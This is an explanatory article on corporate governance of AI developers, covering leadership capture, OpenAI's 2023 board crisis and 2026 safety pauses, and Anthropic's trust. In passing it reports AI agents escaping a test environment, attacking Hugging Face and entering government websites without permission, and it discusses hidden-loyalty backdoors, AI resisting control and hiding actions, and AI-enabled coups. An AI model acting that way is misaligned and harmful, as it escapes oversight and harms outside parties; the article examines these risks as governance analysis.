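# How corporate boards and oversight bodies constrain the leadership of AI developers

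## What capture of an AI developer's leadership means

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In each, a handful of people decide what to train, who may use it and when to tell the public about it. These leaders are subject to checks, meaning people or bodies that can block, reverse or punish their decisions, such as a board of directors, large shareholders, courts, regulators and engineers who can refuse to do the work.

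Capture of an AI developer's leadership happens when one person or a small faction gains control of the company and can use it for their own ends, and no board, owner, staff or authority can correct them any longer. A chief executive whom the board can no longer restrain, but whom a court could still stop, has moved towards capture without reaching it. A company is still captured if the person in control runs it decently for years, because nobody could stop them if that changed.

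### Who can remove a chief executive

In an ordinary American company the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders have no such direct power over management, so their lever is the board. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, the holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason. (Where directors serve staggered terms, shareholders usually have to show cause, or wait.)

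Directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who manages other people's affairs. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A leader whose decision turns out badly is therefore fairly safe in court, but one who enriches himself at the company's expense is at risk if someone with the right to sue finds out.

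A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those it affects and a stated public purpose. The form widens what directors may consider but doesn't much change who controls the company. Shareholders still vote, and the people whom the company affects gain no right to sue. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, warned that such a company can use the public as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that the form would do little even to slow it down. A leader seeking personal power could use the same pretext, because he could nearly always justify the decision he wants by citing one of the three interests.

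A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes and typically choose their own successors. Usually, only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of those duties. When a nonprofit is a company's parent, the nonprofit's board, which no outsider elects, has final authority over who directs the company.

Founders also often keep control through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than other shares of equal value. Suppose the founder's shares have ten votes each and everyone else's have one. A founder who owns a fraction *f* of all the shares casts 10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*) of the votes, which is a majority when *f* exceeds 1/11. Owning just over 9 per cent of the company is therefore enough to choose the board. Anyone with a majority of the votes, however they got them, is a controlling shareholder.

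Legal writing about AI developers has focused mostly on the pull of profit rather than on capture. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this pull "amoral drift", and the protections they consider include shares with unequal votes and self-renewing boards like those of charitable foundations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that all of these take power from shareholders and give it to the board or to a controlling shareholder. This can make capture harder to correct, because protections that stop investors from removing a careful board also stop them from removing one that has allied itself with its chief executive. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that this kind of insulation makes it hard to hold directors to account if they turn to self-dealing or misunderstand their mission.

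### Founder control, bad judgement and regulatory capture

A founder with a voting majority lawfully holds a great deal of power, on terms that investors knew when they bought shares. This founder control is not capture as long as courts, authorities or staff can still stop the founder from using the company for private ends.

Bad judgement is also different from capture. A chief executive who releases a model too early, or borrows against revenue that never arrives, has made a mistake, possibly a terrible one. Capture depends on whether anyone can overrule or dismiss him for it. A leader whom nobody can correct may also make excellent decisions, which tend to hide the problem.

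Regulatory capture, the older term, means that an industry has come to steer the agency that should be regulating it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought this might be an especially serious problem in AI, where people outside the field may not understand the risks. It is indirectly relevant to capture of the leadership, because a regulator that takes its lead from a developer leaves that developer's chief executive with one fewer check.

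Capture of an AI developer's leadership can start from within or from outside. A chief executive can remove the checks on their power, perhaps over years, by filling the board with allies or excluding people who might object from the work. An investor that supplies most of the developer's money or computing power might dictate who runs it, or government officials might install their own candidate and control the models through that person. Investors routinely bargain with developers and governments routinely regulate them, but neither amounts to capture while somebody else can still undo the result.

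Three invented cases test the definition.

A founder owns 12 per cent of a developer and casts about 58 per cent of the votes, because her shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one. Two directors oppose the release of a new model, so she replaces them and releases it. This does not amount to capture, because minority shareholders can still sue her if she enriches herself, regulators can act against the product, and her engineers can leave. But the board no longer constrains her, since she can remove any director who opposes her, and only those other checks remain.

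In another company, the chief executive owns almost no shares. As directors retire, he finds friendly replacements. Only his office may use the strongest model, which is in internal deployment (a developer's own use of a model that it has not released). AI systems under his control replace the engineers who reviewed how the model was used, and also write the reports that the board and the regulator read. The shareholders keep their votes but have no reason to use them, and even if they did, the systems would still follow his instructions. This is capture from within, though each step might have passed for ordinary management. It would not be capture if an engineer could still read the usage records and telephone a large shareholder, and the chief executive had no private control over the systems.

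In the last case, a head of government declares an emergency and forces a developer to accept a loyal official as chief executive. A secrecy order bars the directors from asking what the models are doing. If a court can hear the company's challenge and lift the order, the government has coerced the company, but a check is still working. If the courts decline to hear the challenge and the legislature never learns what happened, a small faction has captured the developer from outside.

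### Why the stakes differ from those at other companies

Capture of a supermarket chain's leadership would mostly harm its owners, staff and customers. The argument that an AI developer is different draws heavily on Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to seize a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to administer them and a workforce to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. AI systems able to do their jobs would end that dependence. The report considers systems far beyond those of April 2025, better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and describes three risk factors.

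One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. In a scenario from the report, a developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would reduce productivity and prevails. Nobody has plotted anything yet, but the system will now carry out unethical orders if they are lawful, which may include an order to tamper with the next model.

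A model could also have a hidden loyalty, serving its users well in general but favouring one person at critical moments. The authors thought this would have been very hard to arrange unnoticed in a prominent model in 2025, because the training took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. Once AI systems do AI research, a chief executive could have them do this work. Each generation of models could then build the loyalty into the next, and a later model could be used in military equipment. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty because their AI would be weaker than the developer's.

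The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Developers already use models internally for months before release. As capabilities grow more dangerous, the case for restricting access to them grows stronger, but the restrictions may not apply to the developer's leader, who can demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability. The leader could then use the models to create the other two risk factors, a loyal workforce and hidden loyalties.

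In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked why arms manufacturers do not stage coups. Davidson answered that weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and that an army buys from several manufacturers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If only one, two or three developers had the most powerful AI, and their systems designed the weapons, fewer companies would have to collude.

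Most of this is conjecture, and the objections to it are serious. All three risk factors depend on AI much more capable than that of 2025, and those involving loyalty, open or hidden, also require governments and armies to deploy the systems. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile of the wider problem, lists forces that could keep power spread out: AI research might never accelerate in the way the argument requires, rivals might catch up, and competition might keep making strong models available to ordinary customers. In a December 2025 interview, the 80,000 Hours host asked Hadshar whether existing checks and balances would prevent all this, and whether the case rested on extreme assumptions about speed. In the summary that accompanies the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar drew attention to gradual dynamics as well as deliberate power grabs, which is a reason to leave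 intent out of the definition of capture.

Davidson has his own doubts. He told AXRP that a hidden loyalty could be discovered five years later, if someone had kept a copy of the model and a better test became available. Armies will probably run hundreds of separate AI systems, which one developer might find very hard to control together. He also granted that a leader who suspects the AI of faking its loyalty would hesitate to spread it. The only close precedents are American companies that backed coups in poor countries. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent but called the number "very made up", so it should not be used as a forecast.

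Readers of *AI-enabled coups*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, raised different objections. One said that politicians who fear a coup could install their own allies to supervise or lead AI companies and call it a safeguard, which would let outsiders capture a company through a supposed check on its leadership. Another argued that preventing human takeover looks much less valuable if it is much less bad than AI takeover and would pre-empt it. Someone replied that anyone attempting a coup would have to trust the AI with so much power that misaligned systems could easily seize it for themselves.

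Capturing a company, though, requires weaker assumptions than a coup against a state, because no army has to be automated. AI only has to be able to do a large part of the developer's own work, most of which happens at a computer, and one person has to decide whose instructions the systems follow. How well the existing checks would respond is uncertain. Davidson said in the same interview that there are few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies, but he did not examine boards or charters to support this, and he agreed with Filan that neither of them knew the companies' exact internal structure.

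### Four conditions for a working check

A board, a court or a group of employees must meet four conditions to be able to stop a capture. These conditions are this reference's own way of organizing the evidence and do not come from any statute or study.

1. It learns of the act in time. A board that hears about a secret project after the leader has what he wanted from it can punish him, if he still lets it.
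2. It has the authority to stop the act. An engineer may know everything and have no power beyond resigning.
3. It is willing to use that authority. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive, or investors whose shares rise with his plans, may know and have the votes and still do nothing.
4. It can make its decision hold. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had him back within days, after employees threatened to leave en masse.

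A check must meet all four conditions to work, so a long list of formal powers is little evidence that it will. Different people and institutions can meet the conditions together. An employee may supply the knowledge, a board may have the authority to act on it, and a court may enforce the board's order. This works only while the people involved can reach one another, and a leader who wants to escape the check will look for the part that is easiest to disable.

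Forethought's risk factors undermine particular conditions. Hidden loyalties and exclusive access keep overseers from learning of the act. A workforce of loyal AI systems undermines the last condition, since directors can dismiss a chief executive and the systems may still follow his orders. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post about power in general, has two similar aims, which are to keep capture difficult and to make it observable through audits.

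In the Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend strong, independent boards, among other remedies. If a developer withholds a powerful capability from the public, they propose giving its directors and other trusted people the same access as its executives. They would also train AI systems to refuse to help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. They concede that a leader who is gaining power could remove many such safeguards. But they argue that some, such as the terms of a government contract, can't be removed without another party's consent, and that many leaders would seek power only if they found the opportunity already open to them.

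## A nonprofit board over a company: OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to build AI for the benefit of all humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a company beneath it that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote on the board.

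The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority, without anyone else's consent, and it chose its own new members. In the autumn of 2023 it had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur.

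### The dismissal of November 2023

On Thursday 16 November Sutskever texted Altman to arrange a video call for the next day. According to *Neuron Makers*, an online history of the field, Altman took it for a routine meeting. He joined from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for a Formula 1 race, and found Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley on the screen. Sutskever told Altman he was fired and that the announcement would follow shortly. Altman asked how he could help. This account of the call comes from *Empire of AI*, for which the journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

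The directors told the public only that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

Toner gave examples on a podcast in May 2024, which Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director without a financial interest, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. OpenAI has said that his ownership of the fund was temporary and that he did not profit from it.

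Similar complaints predated ChatGPT. According to Hao's book, some colleagues of Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic, thought the 2019 deal had given Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them.

Tensions peaked in a dispute over the board's membership. Toner had co-written an academic paper, *Decoding Intentions*, that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot and criticized the hype around ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that Altman objected to the paper and allegedly met directors one at a time to get Toner removed, using their statements against one another.

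The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted during the crisis, argued that the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. Without her, the board would have had five members. Altman and Brockman would then have needed only one more vote to choose her replacement, and with the replacement's vote they could have chosen all the other new members. On this account, the directors had long failed to agree on new members because they all understood how the votes would fall. Gwern inferred Altman's purpose from the vote count. If the inference is right, the board acted at one of the last moments when it still could.

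Sutskever supplied much of the evidence. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had written a 52-page memorandum on Altman's conduct for the three outside directors, mostly from material that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had given him. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared it would leak. Toner gave a similar reason for the directors' secrecy, saying that Altman would have done all he could to stop them if he had suspected anything. So they consulted almost nobody, and Microsoft heard the news only moments before the public.

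### Five days

The directors made Murati interim chief executive. Over the weekend investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return, and on Sunday he went to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. Microsoft was also ready to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology. Nadella said that week that Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

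On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter telling the board that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. About 500 of some 770 employees had signed by the morning, and the number soon passed 700, more than nine in ten. Murati signed first, although she had complained to the board about Altman's management. Sutskever also signed, three days after delivering the dismissal, and said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

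Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Nobody can say how many employees signed for that reason. Some admired Altman, some wanted to save the company, and Toner has said that others were afraid of him.

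The directors also came under legal pressure when a company lawyer told them that they might breach their fiduciary duties if they didn't resign and OpenAI fell apart. In December 2023, Toner accused the company of an "intimidation tactic", Fortune (2023) reported. She had answered that the nonprofit's mission came first. She had a point legally, but it is hard to see how the nonprofit could have pursued that mission if its researchers had moved to Microsoft.

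Late on Tuesday, the fifth day, the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an outside investigation. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

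The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation under Taylor and Summers, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The new directors declared "full confidence" in Altman and returned him to the board that month, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

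### Which condition failed

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman. Even the lawyers who worked for their successors accepted that.

If Toner's account is right, the three part-time outside directors had gone for years without information they needed, and they got the fullest evidence only because two senior executives, Sutskever and Murati, chose to speak. Without that evidence, the directors would have had little to act on.

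Four directors voted to remove Altman on Friday, and by Monday one of them had changed sides. The other three were still a majority of the four remaining board members and could have kept Altman out, but the company would have had hardly any staff left.

The check failed because the directors could not sustain their decision to remove Altman. Employees who threaten to resign together are usually risking their incomes, so a board can wait to see who means it. Microsoft's offer of jobs removed most of that risk and made the threat believable. The share sale gave the same employees a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI rather than move to Microsoft themselves. The board had no successor whom the staff trusted and no large investor on its side, and it had not given the staff an explanation that might have won some of them over.

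A fuller explanation might not have been enough. Murati knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, and Sutskever had written it down, yet both signed the letter. They seem to have decided that the company's collapse would be worse than Altman's return, whatever they thought of his candour.

Altman did not capture OpenAI's leadership when he returned. He did not control the board, which included a member who had voted to dismiss him, and he still faced an investigation. The courts and state attorneys general also kept their powers. But his return showed everyone involved that the board's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, could fail against a popular one. A later board would have to weigh that before using the power again.

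### Was the reversal a failure?

In one view, the board was right to dismiss Altman but lacked the power to enforce its decision. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot supervise him, whether or not any single omission would justify dismissal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, had defended the board from early on. After Toner's interview, he wrote in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that all the evidence since then had supported him. The allegation most relevant to the danger of capture is that Altman misled directors to change the board's composition. If that is true, he was weakening the body that could dismiss him, and the board had good reason not to wait.

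In the other view, the directors acted badly and others rightly stopped them. The technology journalist Kara Swisher, Marcus's opponent in that piece, called them "a clod of a board" with no legitimate reason to question Altman's candour. Her verdict on the evidence looks harsh after what Toner and Sutskever have since said, but the complaint about the directors' method is stronger. They put the livelihoods of 770 people at risk on the basis of a file they had not checked with Altman or, apparently, with many others. Sutskever himself said in his deposition that the process had been rushed and the board inexperienced. Much of his material was second-hand, and he said he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters.

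On this view, the staff and Microsoft acted as a check on the board, which otherwise answered to almost nobody. This is a fair point about boards that choose their own members. If four people can dismiss a chief executive without notice or explanation, they can do so even when they are mistaken or self-interested.

The reversal did not depend on whether the directors were right. Most of the people who signed the letter had not seen the evidence, and the few who had seen it signed for other reasons. The same letter, share sale and offer from Microsoft would have defeated a board with a much stronger case, unless it could have proved that case within a weekend. The episode is therefore discouraging about whether a board can stop a capture, whether or not the directors were right, because a chief executive with the same support could have survived a dismissal he deserved.

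In November 2026 the podcast *Decoder* asked Toner, who now directs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whether she would vote the same way again. She said "of course" and added that the directors had known it would be painful. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she also said that if hopes for the future rest on one person being trustworthy, things are already in a bad way. She would rather have different structures, and more people with more points of view involved. This is a better argument than one about Altman's character, because it would apply equally to a successor whom everybody trusted.

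### The structure since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized, after a year of review by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The reorganization removed the cap on investors' returns, and investors now hold ordinary shares.

The Foundation started with a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Whatever the size of its stake, the Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint all of the company's directors and remove them at any time, so investors who own most of the company cannot choose its board. The stake does mean that the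 Foundation could lose a great deal of money if it slows the company down.

The Foundation's formal power is at least as strong as the old board's. It can dismiss the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so a director who wanted the Foundation to act against the company's board would have to persuade colleagues, most of whom would be voting to remove themselves.

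OpenAI addresses this conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Outside the two boards, only the attorneys general can enforce this duty.

The Safety and Security Committee is the body with the most specific power. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year as an advisory group with ninety days to produce recommendations, and Altman was one of its four members. By September he had left, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair, and OpenAI was calling the committee independent. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it could, together with the full board, delay a release until its concerns were resolved.

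The reorganization put the committee outside the company's control. It is now a committee of the Foundation's board, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even for a model that meets the company's own rules. But a board can normally change the membership of its own committees, so the committee could not defy the Foundation's other directors for long.

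The committee also has to understand what it is judging, but its members are part-time and rely on the company's leadership for briefings, as the directors of 2023 relied on Altman. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the reorganization, cites the coalition Not For Private Gain, which questioned whether the Foundation had given the committee enough staff and resources to do its job.

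### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked for the US government on testing advanced models. He stayed on there as an adviser, and the Foundation said that in that role he would stand aside from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

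Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. According to the Foundation, he is a director of only the nonprofit. At the company he is an observer, who may attend board meetings but not vote.

Christiano gave his reasons the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He saw a meaningful risk of people losing control of AI permanently, and soon. He wrote that AI systems might take over AI research within several months or several years. They could then improve one another so fast that the field would make more progress in algorithms in six months than in almost the whole of the past decade. Developers also train their systems to earn as much reward as possible, which he thought might lead the systems to resist human control and hide what they have done. He put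 the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and said these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. By November he was speaking of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #194*.

He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make the risk acceptable. He called his appointment neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it chose to, for instance by slowing development. He fears AI that nobody controls, rather than capture of the leadership. A director needs much the same things to guard against either danger: a view of what happens inside the company before release, and the power to stop it.

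Critics focused on how few of the Foundation's directors serve only on its board. *OpenAI Report Card* counts eleven directors, of whom only Christiano and Kolter do not also sit on the company's board. Before September there was only one such director. The Foundation's agreement with California's attorney general gave it a year to add a second, and it did so about six weeks before the deadline. The critics call this the bare minimum and suspect that OpenAI timed the appointment to answer a public uproar over its safety record. They also point out that the two directors who joined in July, the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards.

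If a decision needs a simple majority of the Foundation's eleven directors, Christiano and Kolter must persuade four of the nine who also govern the company. Altman is one of those nine, but he is now the only executive among the Foundation's directors, whereas three of the six directors in 2023 worked at OpenAI. By that measure, the board is more independent of management than the one that dismissed him. Whether it is independent enough depends on what ties the other eight directors who govern the company have to it and to Altman.

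*OpenAI Report Card* lists some of those ties, drawing on press reports and documents that came out in Musk's lawsuit. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip maker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI came to more than $2 billion. Such interests give several directors something to lose in a fight with the chief executive, which bears directly on whether they would be willing to start one. The ties don't show that any director voted improperly, and directors can stand aside from particular decisions.

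OpenAI has not disputed the count, and instead defends the appointment by pointing to the kind of person it chose. When it announced the appointment, the OpenAI Foundation called Christiano an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and argued that its governance is stronger with people who challenge prevailing assumptions. Taylor said that Christiano's experience and technical judgement would strengthen the board's oversight. That may well be true, since a director who understands how a model was trained can ask questions that other directors would not think of. But it does not address the critics' complaint, which was about votes rather than knowledge.

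### The pauses of 2026 as a test

OpenAI slowed or stopped its own work for safety reasons several times between July and September 2026, while a committee with power over safety was in place. It is difficult to find out who made these decisions, and therefore whether they show the board's influence over the company.

In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately paused research in which its models could run code or use the internet, then reviewed each piece of work separately before allowing it to restart. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter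 security requirements.

A larger pause followed on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources towards safety. For two weeks OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a central stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, and it kept its largest training run on hold. Altman announced the pause himself on X, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). He wrote that "we" had paused some training and that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. Neither he nor the article mentions the committee.

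On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. The company released GPT-6 Astra two days later with restrictions on its strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described plans for handling actions flagged by OpenAI's safeguards. ChatGPT might ask the user to review the action, while in software that connects directly to the model, the task would stop. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the strengthened protections as a condition of the launch.

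At the end of the month the company held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, traced the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after it disclosed that agents had entered government websites without permission. Beaumont also does not mention the board or the committee.

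Only Altman and people who worked for him explained these decisions in the press. OpenAI's rules would lead one to expect this for an ordinary decision. The company's Preparedness Framework is its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, and "Critical" is one of the levels it defines. Under the April 2025 version, a group of staff advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive or someone he names makes the final decision to release. The committee can ask for information and review management's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The committee therefore has no need to act when management has chosen the cautious course.

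Its public silence is also weak evidence that it did nothing. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leaders had to brief it on the safety evaluations of major releases, so it very probably heard about Astra before the launch. It may have insisted on the restrictions. It may have told management privately that GPT-6.1 Astra would not pass its review, and left Jain to make the announcement. Or it may have received a briefing and raised no objection. All three possibilities are consistent with what OpenAI has published, but only the first two would show that the check worked.

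Christiano joined the committee six days after Astra's release, so he had no vote on it or on the pauses of July and August. He was a member when OpenAI stopped training in late September and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The timing is at most suggestive of his influence, because the company had already slowed itself down three times without him.

Altman's own position weakens the test further, because by September he was publicly calling for the whole industry to slow down. When a board and its chief executive agree on a pause, outsiders learn nothing about what would happen if they disagreed. As far as outsiders can tell, every recorded episode in 2026 involved such agreement. A better test would be a release that Altman wanted and the committee stopped, or a pause that he wanted to end and the committee prolonged. Minutes or a published statement from the committee could reveal such a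 case if one has already happened. Christiano has written that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but they cannot yet verify the committee's part in these decisions.

The committee's best-defined power is over releases, but a leader bent on capture would not need to release a model. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept the model from customers but did not by itself take it away from people inside OpenAI, and a model that only insiders can use is what Forethought means by exclusive access. The Foundation describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, which ought to be broad enough to cover internal deployment. OpenAI's management did restrict internal work in July and August, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee could have forced it to.

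## A trust that elects the board: Anthropic

Anthropic separates the body that oversees the company from the company's own board, whereas at OpenAI nearly the same people sit on both. Anthropic's seven founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, the power to choose most of its directors. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, a second body, which belongs to the founders, has held a narrow majority of the shareholders' votes. These arrangements make it very hard for investors to dictate to the company, but it is less clear that they would stop the founders, or a few of them, from doing so.

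### What the trust can do

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it is a purpose trust under Delaware law, meaning it serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries. It shares Anthropic's own aim, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trustees as independent people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company filed this registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public.

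Beneficiaries normally hold trustees accountable, because they can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. Here the trust agreement gives that role to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders that have held enough of its stock for long enough.

Trustees serve one-year terms and vote among themselves to elect future trustees, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026). The short term lets them drop an idle or compromised colleague within a year, but also one who has fallen out with the others.

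Four of the trust's five seats were occupied when Anthropic filed. Lichtenberg (2026) names the four trustees in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

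The trustees' main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. They do not manage the company or vote on the other matters that go to shareholders. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; only the board can.

The trustees can't simply tell their four directors how to vote. Mondaq's *The Risks Of Designated Directorships*, a guide to general Delaware law, explains that directors owe their duties to the company and all its stockholders, no matter who appointed the directors. A director who harms the company by following an appointer's orders may be personally liable. If the trustees wanted a new chief executive and their directors disagreed, the trustees would have to elect different directors and hope the new ones agreed with them.

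The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain actions, which gives them time to act through the board. loops gives two examples from the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, as it stood before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice would help against a leader who tried to hand a powerful model to an ally outside the company. It would help much less against one who kept the model at Anthropic and used it privately, because there would be no transfer to report.

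### A majority of one

The trust's directors took more than two years to become a majority of the board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston dates this to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, and loops presumes he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October.

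The board then had six members. The trust had chosen three of them: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. Investors had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the other two were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair. If the board split evenly, the certificate let the chief executive break the tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So the trust's majority lasted a few weeks, and for several months afterwards Dario Amodei had the deciding vote when the board was evenly split.

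Anthropic accurately states in its registration statement that the trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" members, but the wording is easy to misread because it counts all seats, including empty ones. With all seven seats filled, a tie could arise only if a director was absent or stood aside. loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again at the listing, so the rule on ties may have changed since.

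One of the trust's four seats may also be less secure than the others. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the registration statement, calls that seat "trickier". Any condition on the seat would matter, because without it the trust would have only three of the seven directors, short of a majority.

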